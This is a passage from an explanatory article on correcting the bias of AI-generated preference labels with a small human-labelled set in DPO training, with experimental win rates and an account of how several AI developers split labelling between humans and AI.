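- **The small set covers the same kinds of responses as the large one.** If the responses came from different models, each pair needs a weight. Suppose the model behind the large set is twice as likely as the other model to write each of the two responses. The pair then counts four times. No weight can help with a kind of response that never appears in the small set.
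- **The AI labels both sets in the same way.** Changing its prompt between the two would make the measured bias wrong.
- **Differences in reward explain people's choices.** The DPO version relies on the Bradley-Terry model. A second version, which directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses, does not.

The second assumption conflicts with how Xu and colleagues choose pairs. They send people the pairs that the AI probably got wrong, so the AI's error rate on those pairs is much higher than on the whole dataset. A developer who used those labels to estimate the AI's bias would overcorrect. Labels meant to measure the bias should come from a random sample, even though each one fixes fewer mistakes.

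### Does the correction work in practice?

In their main experiments, Xia and colleagues simulated a bad AI labeller by randomly reversing 40% of the labels in a dataset, then restored the original label for a random 20% of the pairs. They compared their method with ordinary DPO on the resulting labels and with DPO on all the original labels. In a more realistic test, a 1.7B Qwen model supplied the AI labels and a 30B Qwen model took the place of human labellers. The table gives win rates, as judged by language models, with the policies set to produce fairly predictable text.

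| Task | Source of the AI labels | Mixed labels, ordinary DPO | Mixed labels, corrected | All original or "human" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 40% of labels reversed | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Dialogue | 40% of labels reversed | 55% | 67% | 68% |
| Dialogue | Small Qwen model | 72% | 79% | 84% |

The correction recovered about 90% of what ordinary DPO had lost when labels were reversed at random, but only about 60% when a real model did the labelling. The second figure is probably the better guide, because a real labeller's consistent biases can teach the policy a wrong preference, while random reversals only weaken the right one.

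The version that doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model recovered less. With randomly reversed labels, it recovered between 12% and 41% of the loss on summaries and dialogue. The "human" labels in those tests came from the small Qwen model.

The researchers didn't train a policy on the human-labelled 20% alone for comparison in any of these experiments. The length example shows that at 40% disagreement, AI labels can make an estimate less precise, so the small human set might have done as well without them. The experiments show that the correction is much better than treating both kinds of labels as equally reliable, but they don't show that adding AI labels was better than using the human labels alone.

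### What developers say about who does the labelling

Anthropic's constitutional AI and OpenAI's rule-based rewards both used human labels for helpfulness and AI feedback for safety.

Mu and colleagues describe the detailed instructions that human safety labellers would need if AI didn't do the labelling, which helps explain why OpenAI gave safety labelling to the AI. Under a simplified rule for requests that the assistant should refuse outright, labellers give a short apology and a statement of inability the top mark of 7. They take off one point for each flaw, such as judgmental language, so anyone who follows the rule should give a polite refusal with one judgmental remark a 6. Any refusal that contains forbidden content gets a 1. Once researchers have written rules this detailed, a labeller's own judgment adds little, and humans contribute mostly by writing the rules.

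The Allen Institute relied more on AI for Tülu 3, also taking the preference labels for general tasks from GPT-4o's scores. At Skywork, by contrast, people checked pairs from all kinds of tasks, but only a small share of them.

It is unclear how small that share was. Liu, Zeng and colleagues say people fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, which would be up to 2% of the final dataset. But at 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months, the team would have produced only around 80,000 to 120,000, or less than 0.5%. The paper calls all of these labels human, including those where a language model judged whether each response was correct before the labeller saw it.
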